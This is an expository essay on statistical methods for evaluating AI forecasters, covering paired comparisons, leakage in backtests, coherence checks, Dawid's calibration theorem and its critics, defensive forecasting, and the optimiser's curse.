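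In a paired comparison, the analyst subtracts one system's score from the other's on each question. Suppose Brier scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 across questions, and the two systems' scores have a correlation of 0.9. On 400 shared questions, the difference between their averages has a standard error of 0.006. If each system answered a different set of 400 questions, the standard error would be 0.018. An advantage of 0.02 would be clear in the paired comparison but could easily be luck with separate questions.

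Murphy's comparison with Grok 4.20 shows the effect of comparing systems on the same questions. His system had a Brier Index of 73.3 over two rounds of ForecastBench, and Grok had 70.5 over the one round it entered. On the questions both answered, Murphy's system scored 71.9, so half of its apparent lead came from the easier round Grok missed. The remaining 1.4 points could well be luck (p = 0.51).

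Murphy estimates the uncertainty with a paired bootstrap, which resamples both systems' forecasts together 5,000 times and recalculates the difference each time. When he compares the system with outside systems, he resamples 791 outcomes separately, although many are the same question at different dates, such as 7, 30 and 90 days ahead. This treats linked outcomes as independent and probably makes the intervals too narrow. When he tests the system's own parts, he resamples whole questions, which is safer, but some questions appear in both rounds and he counts them as separate. He acknowledges both limitations.

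*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* uses paired comparisons on questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Claude Opus 4.1 had a Brier score of 0.183 (interval 0.173 to 0.193), and the newer Opus 4.6 had 0.192 (interval 0.181 to 0.203). The interval for the paired difference of 0.009 excludes zero, so the newer model did significantly worse on these questions, even though the two models' individual intervals overlap. The six models' squared errors on the later questions had an average correlation of 0.62. At that correlation, a paired comparison needs only about 38% as many questions as an unpaired one.

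The study also compares each model with a constant forecast equal to the overall frequency of "yes". That forecast scored 0.216, and the four Claude models, which had no search access, scored between 0.183 and 0.192. More than half of their improvement on the 0.25 from always saying 50% was therefore available to someone who knew only the base rate. (The researchers calculated this rate from the same questions, so no forecaster could have known it exactly in advance.)

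### Leaks in backtests

Researchers rarely want to wait months for enough questions to resolve, so they often run backtests, in which an AI forecasts events whose outcomes the researchers already know. This provides thousands of questions at once, but the AI may have access to the answers.

The Polymarket study treats questions as unseen if they resolved on or after 30 June 2025. But it also reports that the training data of three of the four Claude models end later, in July 2025, August 2025 and January 2026, so those models may have learned some outcomes in training. Opus 4.1's data end in March 2025, so its score of 0.183 is the most trustworthy of the four.

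Paleka and colleagues describe several other leaks, one of which is that a question's presence in a backtest can reveal its answer. If a backtest includes only resolved questions, "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" must have resolved "yes", because "no" would not be certain until 2036. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a set by Halawi and colleagues, and at least 10% in one by Tao and colleagues, had resolved early in this way or were trivial for similar reasons.

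Search engines also leak later information. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the 2024 Nobel Peace laureate, with results limited to the months before the announcement. One result, supposedly from January 2024, mentioned the prize. Even correctly dated pages can leak information, because today's search engines rank old pages by what has since become important. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute.

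A second language model audited the results that Murphy's search filters let through and flagged only 1.5% of them. But a single result can be enough to reveal an answer, and the flagged results affected 14 of the 76 audited questions that used web search (18%). The auditor also made mistakes, such as flagging a page about Ethiopia because a link on it mentioned a later date, although the page itself contained no later information.

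Partial leaks have a large effect on scores. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model a leak as moving a forecast part of the way towards the outcome. Suppose that without the leak an AI would have given 0.30 to an event that happened, for a Brier score of 0.49. If the leak moves its forecast halfway to 1, it gives 0.65 and scores 0.12. That is 75% of the improvement that full knowledge of the outcome would produce, because halving the error divides its square by four.

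Such a leak can also spoil a correction. Suppose the AI would forecast 0.30 for every question without the leak, and the leak moves each forecast halfway to the outcome. The forecasts become 0.65 for events that happen and 0.15 for events that don't. They look underconfident, so a correction fitted to them would make the AI's live forecasts too extreme.

The usual check for leaks is to see whether a model does better on questions that resolved before its training data ended. Zhang and Stadie show that this check is unreliable. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after the end of their training data, and four of them still did better on the ones that resolved earlier. Even without a leak, training data is more informative about the period just after it ends than about later months. They also prove that scores alone can't distinguish this advantage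 from a leak, however many questions there are.

They propose adding a reference from outside the backtest, such as a second model whose training ended before any of the questions resolved. If the Brier score of the model under test is 0.05 worse on questions that resolved after its cutoff than on those that resolved before, and the second model's score worsens by 0.03 between the same two sets, the remaining 0.02 estimates the leak. This assumes that, without a leak, both models' performance would decline equally. Another approach looks for a sudden jump in errors at the cutoff, because knowledge should fade gradually if there is no leak. When they applied these methods to leading models, they found one jump that suggested a leak. The usual check flagged five other models, but these methods found no significant leak in them at the dates tested, though they could have missed small ones.

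*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) examines the model's reasoning instead. Its method splits the model's explanation into separate claims, checks when each became known, and uses only verified claims in the forecast. But an explanation may leave out something that influenced the forecast, so the safest evidence still comes from forecasts made before the outcome occurs.

### Testing forecasts before anything resolves

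Analysts can test coherence without waiting for outcomes. In a consistency check, they ask a forecaster for the probabilities of logically related events and look for contradictions. For example, Yuan and colleagues describe a forecaster that gives one event a probability of 0.40 and another 0.50, although the second can't happen unless the first does.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure contradictions by the profit that they would allow. They treat each probability as the price of a contract that pays 1 if the event happens. In one case, a model forecast a stock's return for the next day, measured in standard deviations:

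| Event | Stated probability | Trade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Return from −1 to 0 | 0.4000 | Buy |
| Return from 0 to 1 | 0.3833 | Buy |
| Return from −1 to 1 | 0.8167 | Sell |

The trader pays 0.7833 for the two narrow contracts and receives 0.8167 for the wide one. If the return is between −1 and 1, exactly one of the narrow contracts pays 1, which covers the 1 that the trader owes on the wide contract. If the return is outside that range, no contract pays anything. Either way, the trader keeps the difference of 0.0334. A set of bets that guarantees a profit like this is called a Dutch book.

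To compare cases, Andrews and Sarkar divide the profit by the number of contracts, which gives 0.011 here. This is also the smallest amount by which all three probabilities could move to become coherent. The profit disappears if the two narrow ones each rise by 0.011 and the wide one falls by 0.011.

In one study, 15 models answered questions about 14 related events for each of 100 combinations of a stock and a date, with every question in a separate session. The average guaranteed profit per contract ranged from 0.002 for gpt-oss-120b to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, a factor of about 100. Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, and the more coherent models were generally more accurate. Irrelevant details in the prompt could make gpt-oss-120b's forecasts about ten times as incoherent, and a relevant news headline also made them more incoherent.

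More reasoning may help a model update its probabilities correctly. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found that language models generally broke Bayes' rule when they updated on new evidence, but did far better when they could reason at length and run code. Those tests gave the models an explicit probability problem, whereas a forecaster that answers related questions in separate sessions may not notice that the questions are related.

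A failed coherence check proves that at least one of the forecasts is wrong, but not which one. Forecasts that pass can still be wrong. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster certain that every stock would rise by exactly 150% would be perfectly coherent. A model that has memorised the outcomes would also pass, so these checks can't detect leaks. Adding more events to a check can also uncover contradictions that a smaller set missed.

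Making a model more coherent may not make it more accurate, even though coherence and accuracy are linked. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested ten kinds of check on that year's models. Results on some, such as whether conditional probabilities fit together, had a correlation above 0.9 with the models' Brier scores. The paper also tested a forecaster built to adjust its answers to remove contradictions. This forecaster did better on the checks it was built to pass, but not on other checks, and its forecasts didn't become more accurate.

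One published dataset contains 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve in 2028. An AI's answers can already reveal contradictions, but only the outcomes can show whether events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

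## Does a coherent Bayesian forecaster need to be calibrated?

Coherence doesn't guarantee calibration, since a forecaster can be certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% and still obey the probability axioms. But Philip Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that a coherent forecaster that learns each outcome before making the next forecast must be certain that it will be calibrated in the long run.

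### Dawid's theorem

Suppose a forecaster has a prior over everything it might ever observe. Each evening it states the probability of rain for the next day, given all it has seen so far. Someone else picks a test set of days, using any rule that can be applied to each day before its weather is known. The rule could pick Mondays, days after rain, or days when the forecast was close to 0.3. The forecaster's own prior gives probability 1 to the claim that, if the test set keeps growing forever, the difference between the share of rainy days in it and the average forecast for those days will approach zero.

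The error on a given day is y − p, where y is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, and p is the forecast. Most of the proof follows from the fact that the forecaster always expects its next error to be zero on average, because p is its probability of rain given the past. So by its own probabilities, errors on different days are uncorrelated, and each has a variance of at most 1/4. The average error over n test days then has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n), which is 0.05 after 100 days and 0.005 after 10,000. A standard theorem about fair games then implies that the forecaster must be certain its average error converges to zero as the number of test days grows.

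The feedback condition is necessary because without it, a forecaster can know in advance that its forecasts will look miscalibrated, as with the 100 flips of the coin with two identical sides.

### Comfort or embarrassment

In a comment published with Dawid's article, Joseph Kadane found the theorem reasonable. He took it to mean that he believes he will eventually learn everything that can be learned about tomorrow's rain. On this reading, a coherent forecaster doesn't need to pursue calibration as a separate goal, because it expects updating to make it calibrated.

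Dawid himself found this troubling. Suppose a forecaster states a median for the next day's maximum temperature every evening, and the temperature exceeds the median on 80 of the first 100 days. A coherent forecaster would have treated these results as independent tosses of a fair coin, so it would have given 80 or more such days a chance of about one in two billion. Most people would conclude that its medians are too low. But its median for day 101 already takes the first 100 days into account, so it still gives the temperature a 50% chance of exceeding that median. If it raised the 50% to 80% because of the record, it would be assigning two probabilities to the same event on the same evidence. A coherent forecaster therefore can't recalibrate its own sequential forecasts.

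The theorem implies that a coherent forecaster must assign probability zero to being permanently miscalibrated, even though forecasters are often miscalibrated. This conflicts with what Dennis Lindley named Cromwell's rule, the principle that forecasters should not assign probability zero to anything that could happen. Dawid wrote that this shook his confidence in coherence as a universal theory.

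The zero probability applies only to an infinite record, which nobody will ever see. Kadane pointed out that no finite run of outcomes can contradict a claim about a limit. The one-in-two-billion probability is a more practical worry, because a forecaster that assigns it to a kind of failure common among forecasters seems far too confident.

Seidenfeld (1985) argued that long-run calibration gives no reason to prefer one coherent opinion to another, because every coherent forecaster is sure that it will be calibrated. That is right before the outcomes are known, but afterwards an outsider can check the forecasters' records, which may differ greatly even if both were certain of being calibrated. *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* (Dawid, 1985) shows why such checks are useful, through the theorem given in the section on disagreeing models: if two forecasters disagree forever, at least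 one of them must fail some check that a computer could run. The probabilities that calibrated forecasters agree on still depend on the information they use, so a forecaster with satellite images can settle on different values from one that knows only the season.

### A sequence that defeats any fixed rule

Dawid's 1982 article left open whether some coherent prior could be calibrated whatever happened. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that none can. In his example, the chance of rain depends on the forecast x. The chance is x + 0.5 if x is at most 0.5, and 1 − x if x is higher. It therefore rains 80% of the time after a forecast of 0.3 and 20% of the time after a forecast of 0.8, and no forecast matches the frequency of rain that follows it.

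*Failure of Calibration is Typical* (Belot, 2013) describes a simpler adversary, which it credits to Oakes and to Dawid's reply. Whatever deterministic rule the forecaster follows, the adversary makes it rain on every day with a forecast below 0.5 and on no other day.

A forecaster that starts with a uniform prior over the rate of rain forecasts rain with probability (r + 1)/(n + 2) after seeing r rainy days out of n.

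| Day | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | Dry |
| 2 | 0.33 | Rain |
| 3 | 0.50 | Dry |
| 4 | 0.40 | Rain |
| 5 | 0.50 | Dry |
| 6 | 0.43 | Rain |

By day 100, the forecasts alternate between 0.50 and 0.495. Half of the days are rainy, so a reliability diagram with a bin from 0.45 to 0.55 would look almost perfect. If the analyst splits that bin at 0.5, every day in the lower half is rainy and every day in the upper half is dry.

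Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast of people's behavior can change what it predicts. Suppose drivers avoid a road whenever a traffic service puts the chance of a jam at 50% or more, and crowd onto it otherwise. Then no probability the service publishes will be right.

Dawid's theorem still holds despite this, because the forecaster's prior gives such sequences a total probability of zero. Belot argues that the forecaster's certainty of being calibrated is misplaced. He imagines two players who write an infinite sequence together, taking turns to add a finite block of outcomes. A player who wants to ruin the forecaster's calibration can always do so with long enough blocks, whatever the other player writes. Failure is therefore typical in the topological sense, even though a Bayesian forecaster must be certain of success.

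But "typical" in this sense has little to do with probability. The same kind of player could also stop the frequency of heads from settling at any limit, so the normal behaviour of a fair coin is "rare" too. Belot's result does show that a Bayesian's certainty comes from its prior and not from the set of possible sequences.

### Winning by randomising

The adversary wins because it knows the exact forecast before it acts. Foster and Vohra, in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), let the forecaster pick its number partly at random. The adversary may know the method and the whole history, but it has to choose each day's weather before it sees that day's draw. If the forecaster tosses a coin each day to choose between 0.45 and 0.55, the adversary can't make it rain only after the lower number, because over many days the frequency of rain will be about the same after both.

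The forecaster also has to move to other numbers when the frequency changes. Foster and Vohra proved that some randomised method keeps it calibrated on any sequence whatsoever. According to Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, several journals rejected their paper because they thought the result couldn't be true. Hart's own proof is short:

1. Make it a finite game. There are 1,000 days, and the forecaster can use only the ten forecasts 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95. Nature tries to make the average gap between forecasts and frequencies large, and the forecaster tries to make it small.
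2. Suppose nature has to announce its strategy first, including the odds of any random choices. The forecaster can then calculate the true probability of rain each day and round it to the nearest allowed forecast.
3. Add up the errors. Rounding adds at most 0.05. If the forecaster uses each of the ten numbers 100 times, luck adds at most about √(0.25/100) = 0.05 to the gap. The expected error is therefore no more than 0.10.
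4. Reverse the order. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 covers finite games in which one player wants a high score, the other wants a low one, and both can randomise. If the forecaster has a good reply to every strategy of nature's, it also has a single randomised strategy that does equally well against all of them.

The game of matching pennies illustrates the fourth step, which is the surprising one. Two players each show heads or tails, and one of them wins if the coins match. That player can always win if they know the opponent's choice, but no single choice wins against both heads and tails. If the player tosses the coin, they win half the time against any opponent. The theorem extends this idea to every finite game of this kind.

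The proof requires N³ days to get the error down to 1/N, so an error of 0.01 takes a million days. A tighter calculation reduces the time for an error of 0.1 from 1,000 days to 760. The proof shows that the method exists but doesn't show how to construct it. Others have since constructed methods that work.

### What is it worth to pass?

Someone who knows nothing about the weather could use such a method and look calibrated. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) shows how little the test can reveal even when the forecaster isn't trying to game it. Suppose dry and rainy days alternate forever.

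| Forecasts | Calibrated? | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 every day | Yes | 0.25 |
| 0 on dry days, 1 on rainy days | Yes | 0 |
| 0.1 on dry days, 0.9 on rainy days | No | 0.01 |

The third forecaster is far more useful than the first but fails the test that the first one passes.

More checks, such as calibration on the days after rain, would expose the first forecaster. But Foster and Vohra report a theorem by Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra that a randomising forecaster can pass every check of this kind that a computer could run. Sandroni's broader result covers any test that reaches a verdict after a fixed number of days and that someone who knew the true probabilities would pass with 95% probability. For any such test, an ignorant forecaster has a randomised strategy that also passes with 95% probability, whatever the weather does. This again follows from the minimax argument,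 because if nature had to announce its strategy, the forecaster would know the true probabilities and would pass. Keeping the test secret doesn't help much, because the forecaster can prepare for a random mixture of tests.

These theorems are about tests that one forecaster passes or fails. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart recommend using the Brier score to find expertise. An ignorant forecaster can bring the reliability penalty close to zero, but resolution requires knowing which days differ from the others. They also prove that the reliability penalty can be removed from anyone's forecasts in the long run without losing resolution. The simplest method is to replace each forecast with the frequency of rain so far on days when the forecaster gave the same number. In the example with a hundred days of weather, this would eventually turn forecaster B's 0.8 into 0.6.

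A good calibration record is weak evidence that an AI knows anything about its subject, and developers who reward calibration alone may teach the AI to hedge. A bad record is more informative because it shows that the AI could make its forecasts more accurate without any new knowledge.

### Forecasting by correcting past errors

*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) treats the possibility of calibration without knowledge as useful rather than troubling. Defensive forecasting, which Vovk, Takemura and Shafer introduced in 2005, chooses each forecast to offset earlier errors.

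Their first example only requires the average forecast to match the overall frequency. A forecaster can achieve this by forecasting 0 on the first day and then repeating the previous day's outcome. If the outcomes are 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, the forecasts are 0, 0, 1, 1, 0. After T days, the forecasts add up to the number of events in the first T − 1 days, so the two averages differ by at most 1/T. But the forecasts are otherwise terrible. If it rains independently on 30% of days, their expected Brier score is 0.42, twice the 0.21 from forecasting 0.3 every day.

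The general method lets the forecaster list many goals at once, such as being right on average after rainy days and being right on average when it says about 0.7. For each forecast p it could give, it adds up its past errors, the outcome y minus the forecast, giving more weight to errors from similar situations and similar forecasts. A positive total means that comparable forecasts have been too low. If the total at p = 1 is positive or zero, the forecaster says 1. If the total at p = 0 is negative or zero, it says 0. Otherwise, it looks for a p at which the total is zero and says that. In every case, the new error can't reinforce the old ones, and the average error on each goal shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of forecasts.

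Oakes proved that no deterministic rule can always be calibrated, but this method doesn't need to randomise because its goals have to be smooth. Smooth goals treat forecasts of 0.495 and 0.50 as nearly the same, so an adversary can't exploit a sharp cutoff at 0.5.

A deterministic rule that uses only past outcomes is also coherent, because multiplying its forecasts gives a probability for every possible sequence. So the self-calibrating prior that Dawid doubted does exist if we judge calibration with smooth bins, though it needn't reflect anything the forecaster believes about the weather.

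Perdomo and Recht make clear that the guarantee covers only the record as it will look afterwards. Using past frequencies to predict future events requires a separate assumption, which no theorem about the algorithm can support. The error also shrinks slowly. At a rate of 1/√T, where T is the number of questions, it may still be around 0.1 after 100 questions.

### Intervals that contain the truth 90% of the time

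Forecasters also give intervals for unknown quantities, and a 90% interval can mean two things. A 90% confidence interval comes from a method with 90% coverage, meaning that its intervals would contain the true value in 90% of repetitions of the experiment, whatever that value is. A 90% posterior interval is one that a Bayesian agent believes, after updating its prior, has a 90% probability of containing the value.

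Statisticians call a prior a matching prior if it makes the two intervals coincide. Suppose someone starts with a flat prior over all numbers and measures an unknown number once, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 1. If the measurement is x, both intervals run from x − 1.645 to x + 1.645.

An exact match like this is rare. Suppose the number must be positive, as a mass must, and the prior is flat over positive numbers only. After each measurement, the Bayesian gives a lower limit, which it is 90% sure the number is above, and an upper limit, which it is 90% sure the number is below. The table shows how often each limit is right over many repeats of the measurement.

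| True value | Lower limit right | Upper limit right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 33% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 100% |
| 1 | 89% | 99% |
| 3 | 90% | 90% |

In many problems, the coverage of posterior intervals approaches the stated probability only as the amount of data grows. If the model has several unknown quantities, the forecaster usually has to choose one whose intervals should have the stated coverage, and choosing a different one generally requires a different prior.

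### Are calibration and rational decisions mutually exclusive?

*Are calibration and rational decisions mutually exclusive?*, a two-part post on the forum LessWrong from 2009, discusses this question. The first part reviews matching priors and concludes that Bayesian intervals won't be perfectly calibrated in general. The second part adds Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which is about decision rules.

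Suppose a box contains two types of coin. Type A lands heads 80% of the time and type B 20%. Someone draws a coin, tosses it once and guesses its type.

| Rule | Wrong if type A | Wrong if type B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Say A after heads, B after tails | 20% | 20% |
| Always say A | 0% | 100% |
| Say B after heads, A after tails | 80% | 80% |

The first rule dominates the third because it does better for both types. A rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it, meaning no other rule is at least as good for every true state and better for some. The first two rules are admissible. According to the theorem as stated in the post, under weak conditions the admissible rules are exactly those that minimise expected loss under some Bayesian posterior. Here the first rule is best for someone whose prior for type A is between 20% and 80%, and the second for someone whose prior is above 80%.

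On this argument, a rational agent avoids dominated rules, so it acts as if it had a prior and a posterior. Because posterior intervals rarely have exact coverage, the agent can't be perfectly calibrated in all cases.

This conclusion holds if "calibrated" means that the stated probability is right for every possible true state. Suppose the agent's prior for type A is 90%, which rises to 97% after heads and falls to 69% after tails. If the coin is type B, the agent considers the wrong type more likely whichever way the coin lands. But calibration usually refers to one agent's answers across many questions, with different true states. If 90% of the coins in the box are type A, then 97% of those that land heads and 69% of those that land tails are type A. So the agent is perfectly calibrated across the whole box, though not for each type of coin.

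One commenter made much the same objection. If the prior and likelihood match the process that produces the cases, the Bayesian should be well calibrated. If they don't match, anyone who knows the real process will see miscalibration. The post's author replied that the agent has no method for finding such a prior. If only half of the coins were type A, the right figures would be 80% and 20% instead of 97% and 69%.

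Both seem right. Being rational doesn't give an agent the correct prior, but it doesn't prevent the agent from having it either. When an agent faces many similar cases, it can estimate the prior from them, as with the ten groups of governments in the section on base rates. The author accepted that such cases are best modelled together, but thought this only moved the problem up a level. An agent does still have to choose a prior at that level, but the choice often matters less when there are many cases.

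Admissibility tells us nothing about calibration by itself. "Always say A" is admissible even if every coin in the box is type B.

Exact coverage isn't always desirable either, as another commenter argued. In the example where the unknown number must be positive, suppose the measurement is −2. The usual confidence interval runs from −3.6 to −0.4, so every number in it is impossible. The method still captures the truth in 90% of repetitions, but nobody should be 90% sure that this interval does.

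The post's version of Wald's theorem is also slightly too strong. With infinitely many possible states, some admissible rules are best only for a limit of priors. For example, using a single measurement as the estimate of an unrestricted number is admissible under squared-error loss. This estimate corresponds to the flat prior, which isn't a real probability distribution because it doesn't add up to 1. That prior also gives exact coverage, so an agent can have both admissibility and exact coverage in this problem.

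With three or more such numbers, each of the flat prior's 90% intervals still has exactly 90% coverage, but its estimates are inadmissible. Charles Stein proved in 1956 that another set of estimates has a lower expected total squared error, whatever the true values are. The best-known estimates of this kind shrink all the measurements towards a common point. So coverage and good decisions conflict in some problems but not in others.

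### When the record contradicts the model

Dawid notes that if a Bayesian forecaster's model includes the true process, and the data are sufficient to identify which version of the model is right, its forecasts approach the true probabilities and so become calibrated. If the model leaves out the true process, the forecasts may remain miscalibrated.

Suppose the forecaster assumes that every day has the same unknown chance of rain, independently of the others, but each day actually has an 80% chance of repeating the previous day's weather. Half of all days are rainy in the long run, so the forecasts approach 50% and look calibrated overall. But on days after rain, it rains 80% of the time. More data won't help, because this forecaster uses only the total number of rainy days.

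It could have avoided this with a wider prior. Suppose it had given a 1% probability to the hypothesis that the weather repeats itself 80% of the time, and 99% to the hypothesis that days are independent with an even chance of rain. If the weather repeats on 40 of the next 50 days, the data are about 15,000 times as likely under the first hypothesis, and its probability rises from 1% to over 99%. The forecaster stays coherent throughout. If the first hypothesis had started with a probability of zero, no data could have raised it. But nobody can list every hypothesis in advance. Kadane thought that even listing everything a forecaster might one day learn was beyond human ability.

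Dawid therefore thinks that forecasters should treat their priors as provisional. They choose a check in advance, such as the share of temperatures above the median, and modify or replace the prior if the result had almost no chance of occurring under it. The statistician George Box similarly saw science as a series of Bayesian models that researchers test and discard. Dawid admits that replacing a prior this way is incoherent, because the old prior had already fixed how to respond to every result. He also admits that it doesn't guarantee better forecasts.

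Kadane asked why he should change anything, since his prior had already accounted for the possible results. That would be a good reply if the prior had fully captured his beliefs. But he also said that he could only approximate such a prior in practice, and a bad record may mean that the approximation left something out. In that case, replacing the approximation brings the forecaster's model closer to what the forecaster would have believed on reflection.

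The dilemma is milder for an AI forecaster. Dawid gives the example of a program for medical diagnosis. Its users trust it only while it seems to work, and they change it once its predictions conflict with reality. A user can coherently read an AI's 30% as 20% because of its record, since the AI's number is evidence to the user. Language models often give incoherent probabilities, so Dawid's theorem, which assumes coherence, gives them no reason to be certain of their own calibration.

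## When does maximising expected payoff under one's own posterior give good results?

The standard rule for acting on a forecaster's probabilities is to choose the action with the highest expected payoff, which is the sum of each outcome's payoff multiplied by its probability. Höltgen gives the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it has a payoff of −1 on a dry day and 0 on a rainy one, while leaving it at home has a payoff of 0 on a dry day and −3 on a rainy one. If the probability of rain is p, the expected payoffs are −(1 − p) with the umbrella and −3p without it, so carrying it is better when p is above 0.25.

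Maximising expected payoff under the agent's own posterior is best by definition when judged by that posterior. Two other arguments support this rule. The first is that luck averages out over many decisions. Someone who leaves the umbrella at home on 400 independent days, each with a 10% chance of rain, expects to lose 120 and has a 95% chance of losing between about 85 and 155. The second is the complete class theorem, which *Are calibration and rational decisions mutually exclusive?* uses to argue that any rule worth considering maximises expected payoff under some prior.

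But neither argument shows that an AI will do well by acting on its own probability estimate. The first assumes that the 10% is right, and the second applies to any prior, including a terrible one.

### The calibrated counterpart

Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, compared forecasters by how well they would do in problems with two possible decisions. A forecaster's calibrated counterpart is an imaginary forecaster that replaces each stated probability with the frequency with which events given that probability occurred. Schervish showed that someone who faces the same kind of decision repeatedly gets at least as high a total payoff by acting on the counterpart's forecasts as by acting on the originals.

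To see why, take all the cases with a forecast of f, and suppose the event happened in a share g of them. An action's average payoff across these cases is g times its payoff if the event happens, plus 1 − g times its payoff if it doesn't. The best single action for the group is therefore the one that maximises expected payoff at probability g, which is the action the counterpart's forecast leads to.

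In the hundred-day weather example, when cancelling cost 70 and rain on an open day cost 100, the market organiser lost 3,250 by relying on forecaster B. With B's counterpart, which gives a 0.6 chance of rain on the days when B gives 0.8, she would have stayed open on those days and lost 3,000 in total. When cancelling cost 40, both forecasts led to the same actions and loss. Relying on the counterpart reduces her loss only when cancelling costs between 60 and 80.

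To average over all such decisions, suppose rain on an open day costs 1 and the cost of cancelling is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone who acts on a forecast p then loses, on average, (p − o)²/2 more than someone who knows the weather in advance, where o is the outcome. This is half the Brier score, so B's reliability penalty of 0.01 adds an average of 0.005 per day to the loss.

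The theorem compares a forecaster only with a corrected version of itself, so it can't show which of two different forecasters is more useful. The corrected version also uses frequencies that nobody knew when the forecasts were made.

*Calibration is sometimes sufficient for trusting predictions* (2024), a blog post about experts who use model predictions, accepts that calibration is enough for good decisions only in a restricted sense. This matters when the user knows something that the forecast leaves out. Suppose a calibrated AI gives each of 100 patients a 0.3 probability of being ill, and treatment makes sense above 0.5. A doctor who follows the forecasts treats nobody and is wrong for the 30 patients who are ill. But 40 of the patients have a rash that the AI didn't know about, and 24 of those are ill. A doctor who treats only the patients with a rash is wrong for 22 patients, because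 16 healthy patients are treated and 6 ill ones are not.

### When expected and realised payoffs agree

Calibration at each stated probability is enough for good results when the stakes are always the same, but it can fail badly when they vary. Suppose an AI gives each of 100 deliveries a 0.2 chance of arriving late, and 20 do. A delay costs 1,000 for 90 of the deliveries and 50,000 for the other ten, so the expected total cost is 118,000. But if 15 of the late deliveries are from the first group and 5 are from the second, the actual cost is 265,000, even though the forecasts are calibrated overall.

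Höltgen proves that expected and actual totals agree if the forecasts are calibrated on sets of equal utility. Here, the forecasts for the 90 cheap deliveries must add up to the number of those that are late, and likewise for the ten expensive ones. The proof relies on counting, since the number of times each payoff occurs determines the total, no matter which deliveries are late. The result needs no assumption about true probabilities or independence. If the condition holds for two policies, the one with the higher expected total will also have the higher actual total.

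The condition gets stricter as one compares more policies. To predict the total for the umbrella rule, one needs forecasts that are right on average within each of two groups, the days with forecasts above 0.25 and the days with forecasts below it. To compare that rule with every other threshold, one needs forecasts that are calibrated at each stated value. Over ten days there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of choices, and comparing all of them would require perfect forecasts, because one of the sequences is to carry the umbrella on exactly the rainy days.

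The condition also concerns outcomes the agent hasn't seen yet, but Höltgen argues that a good record makes the condition likely to hold. If a forecaster's probabilities are too high by 0.2 on average over a large population of questions, at most about a tenth of all possible samples of 200 questions would show an error below 0.05. For samples of 500, the share is at most 0.4%. A good record is therefore evidence that the condition will hold, provided that the questions the agent will act on resemble those in the record.

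That condition often fails when an agent chooses where to act. An AI that trades on a prediction market bets where its forecast differs from the price, so its bets aren't a random sample of its forecasts.

### The optimiser's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows how choosing the option with the highest estimated value leads to disappointment on average. Suppose three options are all worth exactly zero, and an analyst estimates each value with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation 1. The estimates are conditionally unbiased, meaning that the errors average zero for any given true value (*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, Ben-Haim, 2020, discusses the term). Yet the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the analyst who picks that option should expect it to be worth 0.85 less than estimated.

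The disappointment grows with the number of options. *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, a forum post, compares 3 options with 30, for which the highest estimate averages about 2.04. It shrinks when one option is clearly better than the rest, since errors then have less influence on the choice. With two options of equal value, the average disappointment is 0.56, but if their values differ by 2, it is 0.21. (In a 2007 correction, Smith and Winkler replaced some of their original figures because of an error in the simulation, but this pattern remained.)

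The curse applies even when the options differ in true value. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option. On average, the estimate for the best option equals its true value, which is at least as high as the chosen option's true value. So the chosen option's estimate is too high on average, or at best correct.

The same thing happens in betting, even when a forecaster is perfectly calibrated at every stated probability. Suppose an AI assigns a probability of 0.60 to each of 1,000 events, and 600 of them happen. The market price was 0.50 for half of the events and 0.70 for the other half.

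| Price of "yes" | Events that happened | AI's bet | Profit expected per contract | Actual profit per contract |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 53.3% | Buy "yes" at 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.033 |
| 0.70 | 66.7% | Buy "no" at 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.033 |

In both groups, the truth was two-thirds of the way from the AI's forecast to the price. The two errors cancel in the calibration record, but both reduce the AI's profit because it bets in opposite directions on the two groups. A fee of four cents per contract would turn the profit into a loss.

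If the truth always lies two-thirds of the way from the AI's forecast to the market price, a gap of 10 points overstates the AI's advantage by 6.7 points, and a gap of 30 points overstates it by 20. So an AI that trades only on its largest disagreements with the market chooses the forecasts with the largest errors. Searching many markets makes this worse. Suppose 100 contracts are all correctly priced at 0.50, and the AI's forecasts vary around that with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest forecast will be about 0.625 on average, so the AI will expect a profit of 12.5 cents on a contract whose true expected profit is zero.

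### Does a correct posterior already allow for this?

A Bayesian can reply that the analyst in Smith and Winkler's example wrongly treated an unbiased estimate as a posterior mean. The posterior mean is the average true value given the data. If the agent computes it for every option and picks the option with the highest, the true value of that option will match its posterior mean on average, however many options there were. The choice depends only on data the agent has already taken into account, so it gives the agent no reason to change its estimate.

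Suppose the true values of three options come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the errors in their estimates also have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 1.20, but the true value of that option averages only 0.60. A Bayesian who knows both distributions halves every estimate before choosing, so the value they expect from the chosen option also averages 0.60. Smith and Winkler propose this remedy, which is the same kind of shrinkage that moved a country's rate towards the European rate.

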